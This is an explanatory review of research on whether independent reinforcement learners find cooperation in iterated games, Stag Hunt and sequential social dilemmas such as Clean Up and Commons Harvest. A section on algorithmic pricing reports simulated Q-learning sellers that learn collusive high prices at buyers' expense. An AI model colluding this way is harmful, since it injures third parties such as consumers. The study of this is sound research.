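At first, the probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperates (p) and after the other player defects (q) fall together. As defection becomes more common, q falls faster than p, so the players become more responsive (p − q) as they become less cooperative. By the time their responsiveness reaches 0.29, neither ever cooperates after a defection, and cooperation has died out. Both players would still return 29% of cooperative moves, but neither makes any, so p has stopped changing.

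*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* proves that identical learners whose responsiveness starts below the threshold c/b never cross it, provided the learning steps are small enough. The push on both probabilities shrinks to zero as responsiveness approaches the threshold. With a higher b/c, the pair in the table can get stuck at the threshold before cooperation disappears. At b/c = 5, for example, the threshold is 0.2, and they would stop at the fifth row, cooperating in one round out of eight.

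This calculation adjusts the probabilities directly. A learner that adjusts scores instead moves more slowly when a probability is near 0 or 1. This changes the shape of the path but doesn't reverse either direction.

### Why responsiveness earns the learner nothing

Against a partner that reacts only to the last move, a learner's expected return is

constant + [γb(p − q) − c] × (discounted number of times the learner cooperates),

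where p and q are the partner's. The learner's own policy matters only through how much it cooperates. Whether it cooperates in reply to cooperation or in reply to defection makes no difference to its return. This is the general form of the tie between tit-for-tat and Always-Cooperate when either plays against tit-for-tat.

The reward pushes learners towards unconditional policies. They are pushed to always cooperate with a partner that responds to them, and to always defect against one that doesn't. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found the same pattern in a setting where agents can see each other's policies. Independent learners that started close to a reciprocal policy cooperated at first, but the gradient pushed them towards cooperating unconditionally. Learners that began from ordinary starting points learned to defect.

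Responsiveness benefits an agent through its partner's later learning. Suppose Alice raises her responsiveness from 0.3 to 0.4 without changing how much she cooperates overall. Her return against Bob's current policy stays the same, but Bob's gradient changes sign. Over his next few thousand updates he learns to cooperate more, and each extra time he cooperates is worth 3 to Alice. An independent learner computes its gradient as if its partner's policy will never change, so it leaves out this gain.

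Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) identify the same gap in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. An agent's actions influence how its partners learn, but an independent learner treats the resulting changes as unrelated to its own actions. The paper describes the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game as "notoriously hard to converge to" through self-interested reward maximisation.

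Learners can also lose cooperation after finding it. When two identical learners are both well above the threshold, p rises to its maximum. If the players occasionally make mistakes, q then keeps rising, because forgiving a responsive partner increases reward. q stops rising only when p − q has fallen to c/b. A partner then earns the same whatever it does, so the rewards don't keep the pair there. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, identical learners that become slightly more forgiving than this never recover, and in simulation they ended up defecting.

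The same work simulated 2,500 learners with random starting strategies, each playing against all the others, with b/c = 2. When all of them learned at the same speed, they all converged to defection. Against such a random population, the initial gradient lowers both p and q for every possible strategy, including tit-for-tat. A reciprocator surrounded by partners who don't respond on average does better by cooperating less. (Learners with different speeds did much better, for reasons that belong with the exceptions.)

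### What trained agents did

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran an early test in which each game began as if both players had just cooperated, a start that should have favoured cooperation. The agents could remember one round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Each game had a 5% chance of stopping after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, w for exploiting a cooperator and −1.5w for being exploited. With games this long, two Grim Trigger players are in equilibrium for any w between 1 and 20.

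They trained pairs of agents with REINFORCE at several values of w. Cooperation emerged reliably only where they describe it as already being the dominant action, meaning the better choice whatever the other player does. Such a game is no longer a social dilemma. Their example has w = 0.5, but by their formula a lone cooperator would then get −0.75 instead of 0. That would make the game a Stag Hunt, where cooperation isn't dominant. Either way, the learners failed to cooperate reliably in the real prisoner's dilemmas.

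The long games and the cooperative first state favoured cooperation, but the payoffs did not, although Lerer and Peysakhovich call these conditions extremely favourable and note that people in laboratory experiments find cooperation in this range. With w = 2, an exploited player gets −3. For a learner that tosses a coin, cooperating lowers its payoff in that round by 2 on average, and the partner's cooperation in the next round raises it by 3 on average. Cooperating therefore benefits the learner only if the partner's responsiveness is above 2/(0.95 × 3), or 0.70. Only about 4% of random partners are that responsive, compared with 21% in the donation game above. The test shows that a good equilibrium and a cooperative opening move aren't enough to make learners cooperate, but it probably understates how often they would cooperate with milder payoffs.

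In Coins, a game on a small grid, picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour lowers that player's score by 2. Over 100 training runs, agents rewarded only for their own score converged on grabbing coins of every colour. This is weaker evidence about learning because these agents saw only the current board, so they couldn't reciprocate.

Shcherbinin and colleagues found that plain policy gradient had an 8% success rate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (95% confidence interval 4% to 15%). The different learning rule they were testing did better. The 8% rate is close to the 4% of random pairs in which both players are responsive enough, but the two figures describe different setups, and in the calculation behind the 4%, some pairs with one responsive player could also end up cooperating. In both setups, most starts lead away from cooperation.

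Shcherbinin and colleagues trained neural networks on a short prisoner's dilemma, and all 25 runs with ordinary independent learners ended in mutual defection. Cooperation spiked early in training, while the policies were still close to random, then disappeared. But these agents had no memory, so, as in Coins, they couldn't learn a responsive policy.

### Stag Hunt, where a reliable partner is enough

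In Stag Hunt, the only obstacle to cooperation is the risk that the other player won't cooperate. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives each hunter 5 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for waiting for a stag alone.

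If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability y, going for the stag gives an average reward of 5y, while going for the hare always gives 3. The stag is therefore the better choice only when y is above 0.6. A partner who goes for the stag half the time isn't reliable enough, even though both hunters would prefer to share the stag.

In the square of policy pairs, the horizontal axis is the first hunter's probability of hunting the stag and the vertical axis is the second's. The stag equilibrium is in the top right corner and the hare equilibrium is in the bottom left. When both probabilities are above 0.6, both rise, and when both are below 0.6, both fall. When one is above 0.6 and the other below, the higher one falls and the lower one rises. The hunters then reach the stag equilibrium if the lower probability crosses 0.6 first, and the hare equilibrium if the higher one does.

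The boundary between the two outcomes slopes down from left to right through the point (0.6, 0.6). If the hunters adjust their probabilities directly by gradient ascent, the boundary is the straight line where the two probabilities add up to 1.2. Starting points above the line, which form a triangle covering 32% of the square, lead to the stag, and those below it lead to hares.

How much of the population must already hunt stag for cooperation to spread depends on the value of a hare. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the rule for a population in which successful strategies spread. If a hare is worth a fraction *a* of a hunter's share of the stag, stag hunting spreads only when more than a fraction *a* of the population already hunts stag. Most starting proportions therefore lead to cooperation only if *a* is below one half.

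The learning rule also moves the boundary. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated the boundary exactly for two players in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. Under replicator dynamics, a player shifts towards actions that earn more than that player's average. With a hare worth two-thirds of a share of the stag, the boundary is a curve from the top left corner to the bottom right, bulging towards the cooperative corner, and 26.4% of starts lead to the stag. Under direct gradient ascent on the same game, the boundary would be straight and 22% of starts would lead to the stag.

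Shcherbinin and colleagues measured 27% for plain policy gradient, in line with these calculations. A separate set of 100 runs also gave 27% (confidence interval 19% to 36%), and another 80 runs gave 31%. Most random starts therefore led to the worse equilibrium, even though Stag Hunt offers no temptation to exploit a cooperator. The figure for the repeated prisoner's dilemma was only 8%, perhaps partly because an average partner there isn't responsive at all, while an average partner in Stag Hunt is at least partly reliable.

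### Stable cooperation can still be hard to reach

These results don't necessarily contradict the counting arguments, in which 71% of self-cooperators but only 13% of self-defectors were stable at b/c = 3. Those shares don't determine where a pair of learners will go from a typical start.

In the square of reactive strategies (p, q), with patient players and b/c = 3, strategies with p = 1 cooperate fully with themselves and are stable when q is at most 2/3. Those with q = 0 defect fully with themselves and are stable when p is at most 1/3. Judged by these two edges of the square, cooperation looks twice as robust as defection.

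When two identical learners start at a random point in the square and follow the gradient, they move along a circular path whose distance from tit-for-tat determines the outcome. All starts more than 2/3 away, which make up 65% of the square, end in mutual defection. About 20% end in full cooperation, and the remaining 15% get stuck at the threshold with some cooperation left. About two-thirds of all starts therefore end on just a third of the defecting edge. Identical starts also favor cooperation, because they guarantee a responsive player an equally responsive partner. With independent starts, both players are responsive enough in only about 4% of pairs.

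Whether the learner drifts to defection depends on how its partner reacts to it. Near a stable cooperative strategy, the partner reliably punishes defection, so the learner loses by defecting. At a typical starting policy, the partner barely reacts, so a learner that defects saves the cost of cooperating, c, and loses little later.

A higher benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) followed the payoff gradient for identical players across the full space of memory-one strategies, with b/c = 10. They started from an even grid of 6,561 points and stopped each path when it reached the edge of the space. By the earlier formulas, 93% of self-cooperators are stable at that ratio, compared with only 3.5% of self-defectors.

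| Where the path ended | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the edge | 2,964 | 45% |
| At an interior point where the gradient is zero | 387 | 6% |

Cooperation was 27 times as common as defection among the stable strategies, but only 1.3 times as common among the outcomes of learning. The gradient initially lowered all four cooperation probabilities at half of the starting points and raised all four at only 22%. Yet more paths ended in full cooperation than in full defection. An early decline in cooperation can reverse before selfish learners reach mutual defection if the benefit of cooperation is large enough.

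## When selfish learners cooperate anyway

Pairs of independent Q-learners often learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although independent policy-gradient learners usually end up in mutual defection. Some pairs of Q-learners learn to cooperate even when they start from mutual defection.

### How Q-learning can leave mutual defection

A Q-learner keeps its estimates in a table, with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After each round, the learner updates only the estimate for the action it just took:

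new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest round gets. Most studies use an "ε-greedy" rule, under which the learner picks an action at random in a small share ε of rounds (exploration) and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate.

A Q-learner that remembers one round plays one of the 16 deterministic strategies nearly all the time, and switches only when the estimated value of one action overtakes that of the other. It either responds fully to its partner or doesn't respond, whereas a policy-gradient learner that starts out about equally likely to cooperate or defect hardly reacts to its partner. A Q-learner's estimate for an action doesn't change while it isn't taking that action, even if the estimate is out of date.

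Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that stale estimates can lead two learners out of mutual defection. Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, so that mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0, and let γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Both players have just defected, they never explore, and they start with these estimates:

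| State | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| After mutual cooperation | 3 | 4 |
| After mutual defection | 1 | 1.5 |

At first both players defect and get nothing, so their estimate for defecting falls from 1.5 towards 0. The estimate for cooperating stays at 1 because neither player tries it. After ten rounds the estimate for defecting is below 1, and both players cooperate. That puts them in the top row, where defecting still has the higher estimate, 4, so they defect again and alternate for a while. Each defection after mutual cooperation lowers that estimate, and after eight more rounds it is below 3. From then on, both cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards its true value of 5. They have learned Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, provided they still prefer to defect after a round in which their moves differed.

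The proof requires an optimistic start, in which the learners' initial estimate of the return from cooperating after mutual defection is higher than the actual return from defecting forever. It also requires self-play, in which both players use the same table of estimates. When one player first tries cooperating, the other does too, and each earns 2. If the other player had still been defecting, the one who cooperated would have lost 1. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They also trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, first against a random player and then against itself. It reached Win-Stay-Lose-Shift after about 6,000 iterations.

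### Two separate learners

With one round of memory and rare exploration, only three strategies can be stable when both learners use them: Always-Defect, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived how much the learners must value the future in the donation game:

- Grim Trigger needs γ > c/b.
- Win-Stay-Lose-Shift needs γ > c/(b − c).

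The second threshold is higher because two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players answer a defection with just one round of mutual defection. The defector gains c at once and loses b − c in the next round. Grim Trigger retaliates for longer, but two Grim Trigger players rarely return to cooperation after a random move, so only Win-Stay-Lose-Shift cooperates robustly. Tit-for-tat is not on the list because exploration breaks its tie with Always-Cooperate, which then earns more against tit-for-tat if γ is above c/b.

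Similar conditions hold when the penalty for defecting comes from something other than the partner. Geng and colleagues find that when agents meet strangers and can see a stranger's reputation with probability q, cooperating only with those in good standing is stable if γq > c/b. In another of their games, any defection degrades the environment, which lowers the benefit of cooperation from b₁ to b₂ until both players cooperate again. In that game, even unconditional cooperation is stable if γ > c/(b₁ − b₂).

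Always-Defect is stable at every discount factor, so these conditions show that cooperation can last but don't guarantee that learners will find it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how often two separate learners reach cooperation, using a close relative of Q-learning. When learners jumped straight to the best reply, at most 1.6% of starts led to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, whatever the payoffs. With small, perfectly informed steps, the share rose to 40–50% at best. When learners had to estimate values from a finite sample of rounds, which made their estimates noisy, it rose above 80%.

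Luck helps because it dislodges some strategies more easily than others. A learner abandons a strategy when chance reverses the order of two estimates, which is likelier when they are close together. If both players always defect, defecting beats cooperating by c in every state. If both use Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, the smallest gap is γ(b − c) − c. The second gap is the larger one when

γ > 2c/(b − c),

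which is twice the threshold for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to be stable at all. This is the limit for rare exploration of a formula that Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, derived for any prisoner's dilemma. At b/c = 3, no discount factor below 1 satisfies it. At b/c = 5 the threshold is 0.5, and exploration raises it, to 0.63 when a tenth of moves are random and 0.83 when a fifth are.

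Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each for 200 million rounds from ten different starts. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome gets at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near and above the threshold, one player exploited the other much of the time, and the two players were in each role about equally often. The formula therefore predicts where defection stops dominating better than it predicts where full cooperation begins.

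### Learning rate, patience and exploration

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, mapped how much two Q-learners cooperate at each combination of learning rate and discount factor. They averaged 50 runs at each point and discarded the first four million rounds of each run. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) reproduce the map in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. When the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high, the pair cooperates most of the time, using something like Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Some cooperation remains when both are low. When the learning rate is high, cooperation almost disappears.

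These learners started with estimates near zero, the payoff from endless mutual defection in this game, so they did not need an optimistic start. The payoffs were favorable to cooperation, though. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, exploiting a cooperator gave 1.2 and being exploited gave −0.2, which makes it a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6.

With the same payoffs, fast learning can end cooperation after a single chance defection. At γ = 0.9, two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players value cooperating after mutual cooperation at 10 and defecting at 9.3. If one defects by chance, the other gets −0.2, then a round of mutual defection, then a return to cooperation, which is worth 7.9 in total. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the second player's estimate for cooperating drops from 10 to 9.8, and it keeps cooperating. With α = 0.9, the estimate drops to 8.1, below the one for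 defecting, so the player abandons the strategy. This happens at any learning rate above a third. Mutual defection is more stable, because a partner that cooperates by chance only makes defecting look better.

The drawback of slow learning is how long it takes. The round-by-round learners of Barfuss and Meylahn needed about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer kept α and ε at 0.1 or above in their main test, because at lower values the outcome often still depended on where the learners started after 200 million rounds. Geng and colleagues found that when learners average over batches of experience, the chance of leaving an equilibrium falls exponentially with batch size.

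Simulated populations mostly follow the same pattern. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where agents also respond to reputation, raising the learning rate at γ = 0.9 took the population from high cooperation to full defection. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) finds that low learning rates and high discount factors generally help. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports an exception for agents on a grid that watch many neighbours. These agents meet each state so rarely that faster learning helps them. Patience mattered more in that model, and cooperation was negligible whenever γ was 0.7 or less.

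Learners need some exploration, or random moves, to escape mutual defection, but too much makes a partner's retaliation hard to tell from noise. In the self-play experiments of Bertrand and colleagues, no run cooperated at an exploration rate of ε = 0.2, even from an optimistic start. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that, in a game where the environment responds to behaviour, exploration helped cooperation recover after a collapse.

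Too little exploration can also make learners cooperate by mistake. Geng and colleagues analysed learners with no memory, for whom defecting is always better. If these learners start with optimistic estimates, they can still cooperate most of the time when ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or 0.42 at b/c = 3. While both cooperate, they rarely try defecting, so their estimate of its value rises slowly. Once it exceeds their estimate for cooperating, both defect, get low payoffs because the other is defecting too, and quickly lower the estimate again. With more exploration, they would learn that defecting is better and stop cooperating.

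### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Two competing sellers are in a social dilemma because each can win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. The best-known experiment on how learning algorithms handle this is *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. Their Q-learners set prices in a simulated market, choosing from a grid of 15 prices as exploration faded out. They settled on prices above the competitive level, which is the level where neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and both prices later returned to the high level. The first seller earned less overall than it would have without the cut.

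Buyers lose money when sellers cooperate this way. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as agents earning more than they would in competition, at the expense of a third party. Neither seller's reward includes the buyers' losses, so the learning process does not discourage the sellers from causing them. Bertrand and colleagues note that economists treat this outcome as a harm, while machine-learning researchers usually treat it as an achievement. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins only when several competitors used it.

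Economists disagree about whether the simulated sellers really reciprocate. Calvano and colleagues later separated "genuine" collusion from "spurious" high prices, which come from optimistic starting estimates or a lack of memory. They counted their own result as genuine because the rival answered price cuts and because high prices depended on the discount factor. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) collects several findings against that reading:

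- Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that a price war follows a price *rise* as well as a cut.
- Strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same sequence of a cut, an answering cut and a recovery. A proper test would have to try every possible deviation, which is feasible with two prices but not with 15.
- When researchers switched learning off and paired sellers from separate training runs, prices fell back to the competitive level on average. The sellers had overfitted to the partners they trained with.

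The first finding is weaker than it looks. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift also defects after any round in which the two players chose differently, including one in which the partner cooperated and the player defected. Such an indiscriminate reaction can still make undercutting unprofitable, which is enough to keep prices up. But Epivent and Lambin saw the same reaction among sellers that had learned to charge less than the competitive price and so had no collusion to protect.

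The rematches are harder to dismiss. A reciprocal strategy such as tit-for-tat works with any partner that uses it, but these sellers had learned habits that suited one particular rival. Prices did stay high with new partners when each seller could see only its own last price. Retaliation wasn't keeping those prices up, though, because the sellers couldn't see a rival's price cut.

Another objection is that the sellers cooperate only because their exploration fades away before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Meylahn and Schäfer answer this for the prisoner's dilemma with learners that never stop exploring and still spend most of their time in cooperative strategies when the payoffs allow it. They don't call this collusion, because firms would also need a reason to choose such an algorithm.

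The simulations also differ from real markets. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) argues that both genuine and spurious collusion depend on sellers updating their prices at the same time and seeing each other's current price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market, so a firm would have to train it beforehand or program the strategy by hand. The experiments are strong evidence that selfish learners can reach high prices nobody programmed, but much weaker evidence that reciprocity produced those prices.

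### Oases of cooperation

The Q-learners above mostly used small tables. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) instead trained neural networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They used two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks and the policy-gradient method PPO, and varied the learning rate and discount factor. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and each agent saw the full history. When two deep Q-networks learned together, they ended up always defecting at nearly every setting they tried. PPO agents defected most of the time.

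Barnett and Burden next ended each game at a random point between rounds 1 and 100, so that the learners wouldn't know which round was last. Cooperation did not increase. They concluded that the learners were failing to find a cooperative equilibrium, but a game capped at 100 rounds still has a last possible round. An agent that can count the rounds has the same reason to defect as before.

Cutting the agents' memory increased cooperation most, perhaps partly because it stopped them from counting. PPO agents that saw only the last round cooperated at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a discount factor of 0.9. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect, so they mostly defected. Deep Q-networks that saw five rounds were moderately cooperative in one small region of settings, and the paper's title refers to these cooperative regions as oases.

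Sharp drops also appeared when a single agent trained against a fixed opponent that played tit-for-tat until a random round and then defected for good. The best agents chose the same move as tit-for-tat in up to 85% of sampled situations. For PPO, the best setting was a learning rate of 0.0001 with a discount factor of 0.96. At the neighbouring setting, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent's choices were unrelated to tit-for-tat's. Because a fixed opponent doesn't learn, the drops can't be caused entirely by two agents adapting to each other.

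Barnett and Burden also trained agents against fixed opponents before pairing them with each other. Deep Q-networks that had learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat switched to constant defection almost as soon as they met each other. PPO agents that had first faced the opponent that turns to defection later cooperated about 90% of the time. But they also lost most of their resemblance to tit-for-tat, so a defector could have exploited them.

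Later work also finds that the settings matter a lot and that fast learning is risky, but it finds a broad cooperative region where Barnett and Burden found scattered points. Much of the difference could come from the payoffs. In the general prisoner's dilemma, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is an equilibrium when γ is above (T − R)/(R − P). According to Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, it is more stable than Always-Defect when γ is above (T + P − R − S)/(R − P). Both expressions assume that exploration is rare.

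| Study | T, R, P, S | Equilibrium if γ is above | More stable than Always-Defect if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 1.2, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Barnett and Burden | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the textbook payoffs, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is unstable at any discount factor below 1, so agents that remember one round lose the only robust form of cooperation that Q-learners find. Barnett and Burden also trained their pairs for far fewer rounds, about 100,000 for the deep Q-networks and 400,000 for PPO, while the table-based learners of Barfuss and Meylahn took about a million. Neural networks do not in themselves prevent cooperation, since the deep Q-network of Bertrand and colleagues learned to cooperate, though only with a copy of itself.

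## When cooperation takes more skill than defection

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two actions. But hunting in a group or sharing a fishery takes a long sequence of actions, and a learner has to find out both how to do these things and whether they are worth doing. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built games of this kind, which they called sequential social dilemmas.

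No single action in these games counts as cooperating, so the researchers classified whole policies. They measured a behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and called policies with low values cooperative and those with high values defecting. They then paired the two kinds of policy and averaged the scores to get the usual payoffs R, S, T and P. A game counts as a sequential social dilemma if those four payoffs form a social dilemma.

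### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 and grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player who takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Hits earn nothing, but the shooter has all the apples while the other player is gone. Cooperating just means leaving the other player alone.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Cooperating means hunting together. Some wolves learned to meet first and hunt as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

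The agents were independent deep Q-networks that saw only part of the map. Leibo and colleagues varied the environment and then the agents themselves.

| Change | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcer apples, or longer absence after a hit | More attacks | |
| Larger bonus for a joint capture, or wider capture radius | | More joint hunting |
| More weight on future rewards | More attacks | More lone hunting |
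| More stored experience to learn from | Fewer attacks | More joint hunting |
| Larger neural network | More attacks | More joint hunting |

Patience undermined cooperation here, although it helps to stabilise it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering this is probably because an attack benefits the shooter only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone, since one player couldn't eat them all.

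Extra capacity made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack (last row of the table). The payoffs can't explain this difference, because both games produced prisoner's dilemmas when Leibo and colleagues worked out R, S, T and P. Their explanation is that defection is the harder policy in Gathering, while cooperation is the harder policy in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes coordination that a lone wolf doesn't need.

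They compared only two network sizes, and the default had just two layers of 32 units, so we can infer little about how far the trend continues. The result still suggests caution about peaceful agents in Gathering, since some may be peaceful only because they can't aim yet. When training changed how often agents fired, the change was almost always an increase.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Researchers now use two other games more often. One is Commons Harvest, which is based on the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Its apples grow in patches, and the more apples remain near an empty spot, the sooner a new one grows there. Once a patch is empty, nothing grows back, so agents cooperate by leaving some apples uneaten.

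In Clean Up, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of nearby apples, which stop growing altogether once the waste passes a certain level. Agents can clear the waste, but this earns them no reward, and they can't pick apples while they do it. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) classes both games as intertemporal dilemmas, in which selfish actions benefit the agent quickly but harm the group later.

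Independent learners still do badly in both. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained independent PPO agents with eight random seeds per game and compared them with agents whose training reward also counted the others' rewards. They included a much simpler game, Escape Room, in which at least three of the five agents must pull a lever in the same step to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 reward, and the open door gives 10 to every agent standing at it.

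| Game | Agents | Group return, own reward only | Group return, others' rewards included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 5 | 248 | 1,530 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 211 | 657 |
| Escape Room | 5 | −0.3 | 17 (the maximum) |

In Commons Harvest, the agents trained on their own reward ate their apples, on average, at step 46 of 1,000, so they stripped the map almost immediately.

Escape Room is hard only because of its incentives. If five agents choose at random among the three actions (stay, lever, door), at least three pull the lever on the first step about one time in five. The agents therefore see the door open often enough, but whoever pulls the lever is penalized while someone else collects the reward.

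Clean Up adds a delay. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to clean, and the extra apples appear 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, each of them is worth 0.37 of an apple today, and the cleaner can expect to eat only one in five. Cleaning therefore has to produce nearly 14 extra apples to be worthwhile for a selfish agent. If all five agents shared one reward, three would be enough. Sharing the reward removes the factor of five, but the discount from the delay remains however the agents divide the reward.

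Random exploration also rarely produces a clean river. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. If each of seven agents cleaned at random 10% of the time, three or more would clean at once in under 3% of steps, and one such step would not clean the river. Agents trained on their own reward collected nothing, compared with 970 under a shared reward. In the same study's Coop Mining game, gold takes several agents to mine but gives each miner a large reward. Agents trained on their own reward reached 446 in that game, compared with 726 under a shared reward.

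Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, avoided the exploration problem by teaching the skills first. They trained a single agent, then added players one at a time, each still learning from its own reward. For Clean Up, they initially tuned the single agent with pollution capped at the level where apples stop growing, so that any cleaning produced some apples. In the full game with seven players, three cleaned at the start of an episode, left to eat once apples appeared, and returned to cleaning only when the apples stopped appearing. The players knew how to clean but cleaned less than was good for the group.

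In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but the apple supply collapsed in groups of five to seven. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple but bears only its share of the loss of future ones, which is all of it for a lone agent and about a seventh in a group of seven. These agents had learned the game alone, so not knowing how apples regrow can't explain the collapse.

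Skill can even make the outcome worse. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that the group reward of independent learners in Harvest peaked early in training, then fell and settled well below that peak, probably because the agents first learned to collect more apples and then became good enough to strip the patches.

### When the gradient gets too little signal

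Even a learner with good reasons to cooperate can miss the opportunity if it rarely comes up. *Policy search with rare significant events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2022) isolates this problem by using one learner and partners whose behaviour never changes.

At each step, the learner meets a potential partner. Both announce how much they would invest, and then each accepts or declines. If both accept, the episode ends, and a learner who invests x with a partner who invests y receives

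5x + 5y − x²/2.

Considering only its own investment, the learner does best at x = 5. But partners accept only someone who invests at least as much as they do, so the best plan is to invest 10 and hold out for a partner who also invests 10, for a payoff of 50.

Only a share p of the partners were interested in cooperating. The others always refused, and those steps gave no reward. Episodes could last up to 100/p steps, so lowering p added unrewarded steps but left the expected number of interested partners in a full-length episode at about 100.

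Ecoffet and colleagues compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES draws 14 sets of policy parameters at random, plays an episode with each, and shifts its next draws towards the highest-scoring sets. When every partner was interested, both methods typically scored between 45 and 48. When only one in ten was interested, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO fell to 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one.

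PPO updated its policy after every 4,000 steps. At p = 0.1, about 3,600 of those steps gave no reward regardless of the learner's actions, which left little information about which choices were better. CMA-ES uses only the total reward for each episode, so steps without reward don't affect it. The small network's score is close to the 25 that a learner would average by investing 10 and accepting the first willing partner. Many of the small-network policies did accept anyone, so they had learned to cooperate but not to choose between partners.

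Direct search might still fail on Clean Up. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish rare events, which happen regardless of the policy, from sparse rewards, which an agent may never see unless it already behaves well. If none of the 14 policies cleans enough for an apple to grow, they all score zero and CMA-ES has no basis for choosing among them. CMA-ES also searched over only 34 numbers. And because it selects for the learner's own total, the learner would still be tempted to let others clean.

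### Telling a failure of incentive from a failure of skill

When agents fail to cooperate, the simplest way to check whether selfishness is the cause is to train the same agents on a shared reward. If they then cooperate, their networks can represent the cooperative policy and their learning algorithm can find it. If they still don't cooperate, selfishness can't fully explain why.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) gives an example of agents that fail to cooperate without being selfish. In Clean Up, a table-based Q-learner scored −0.16 per step even with added rewards for cooperating, while programs written by a language model and revised three times scored 2.75. All ten agents ran the same program, so none could exploit the others, but the language model still had to determine how many should clean. Too few cleaners and too many can give the same score, and the programs improved more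 when the model was also given measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward. The comparison exaggerates the Q-learner's weakness because the programs could see the whole map and use ready-made route-finding.

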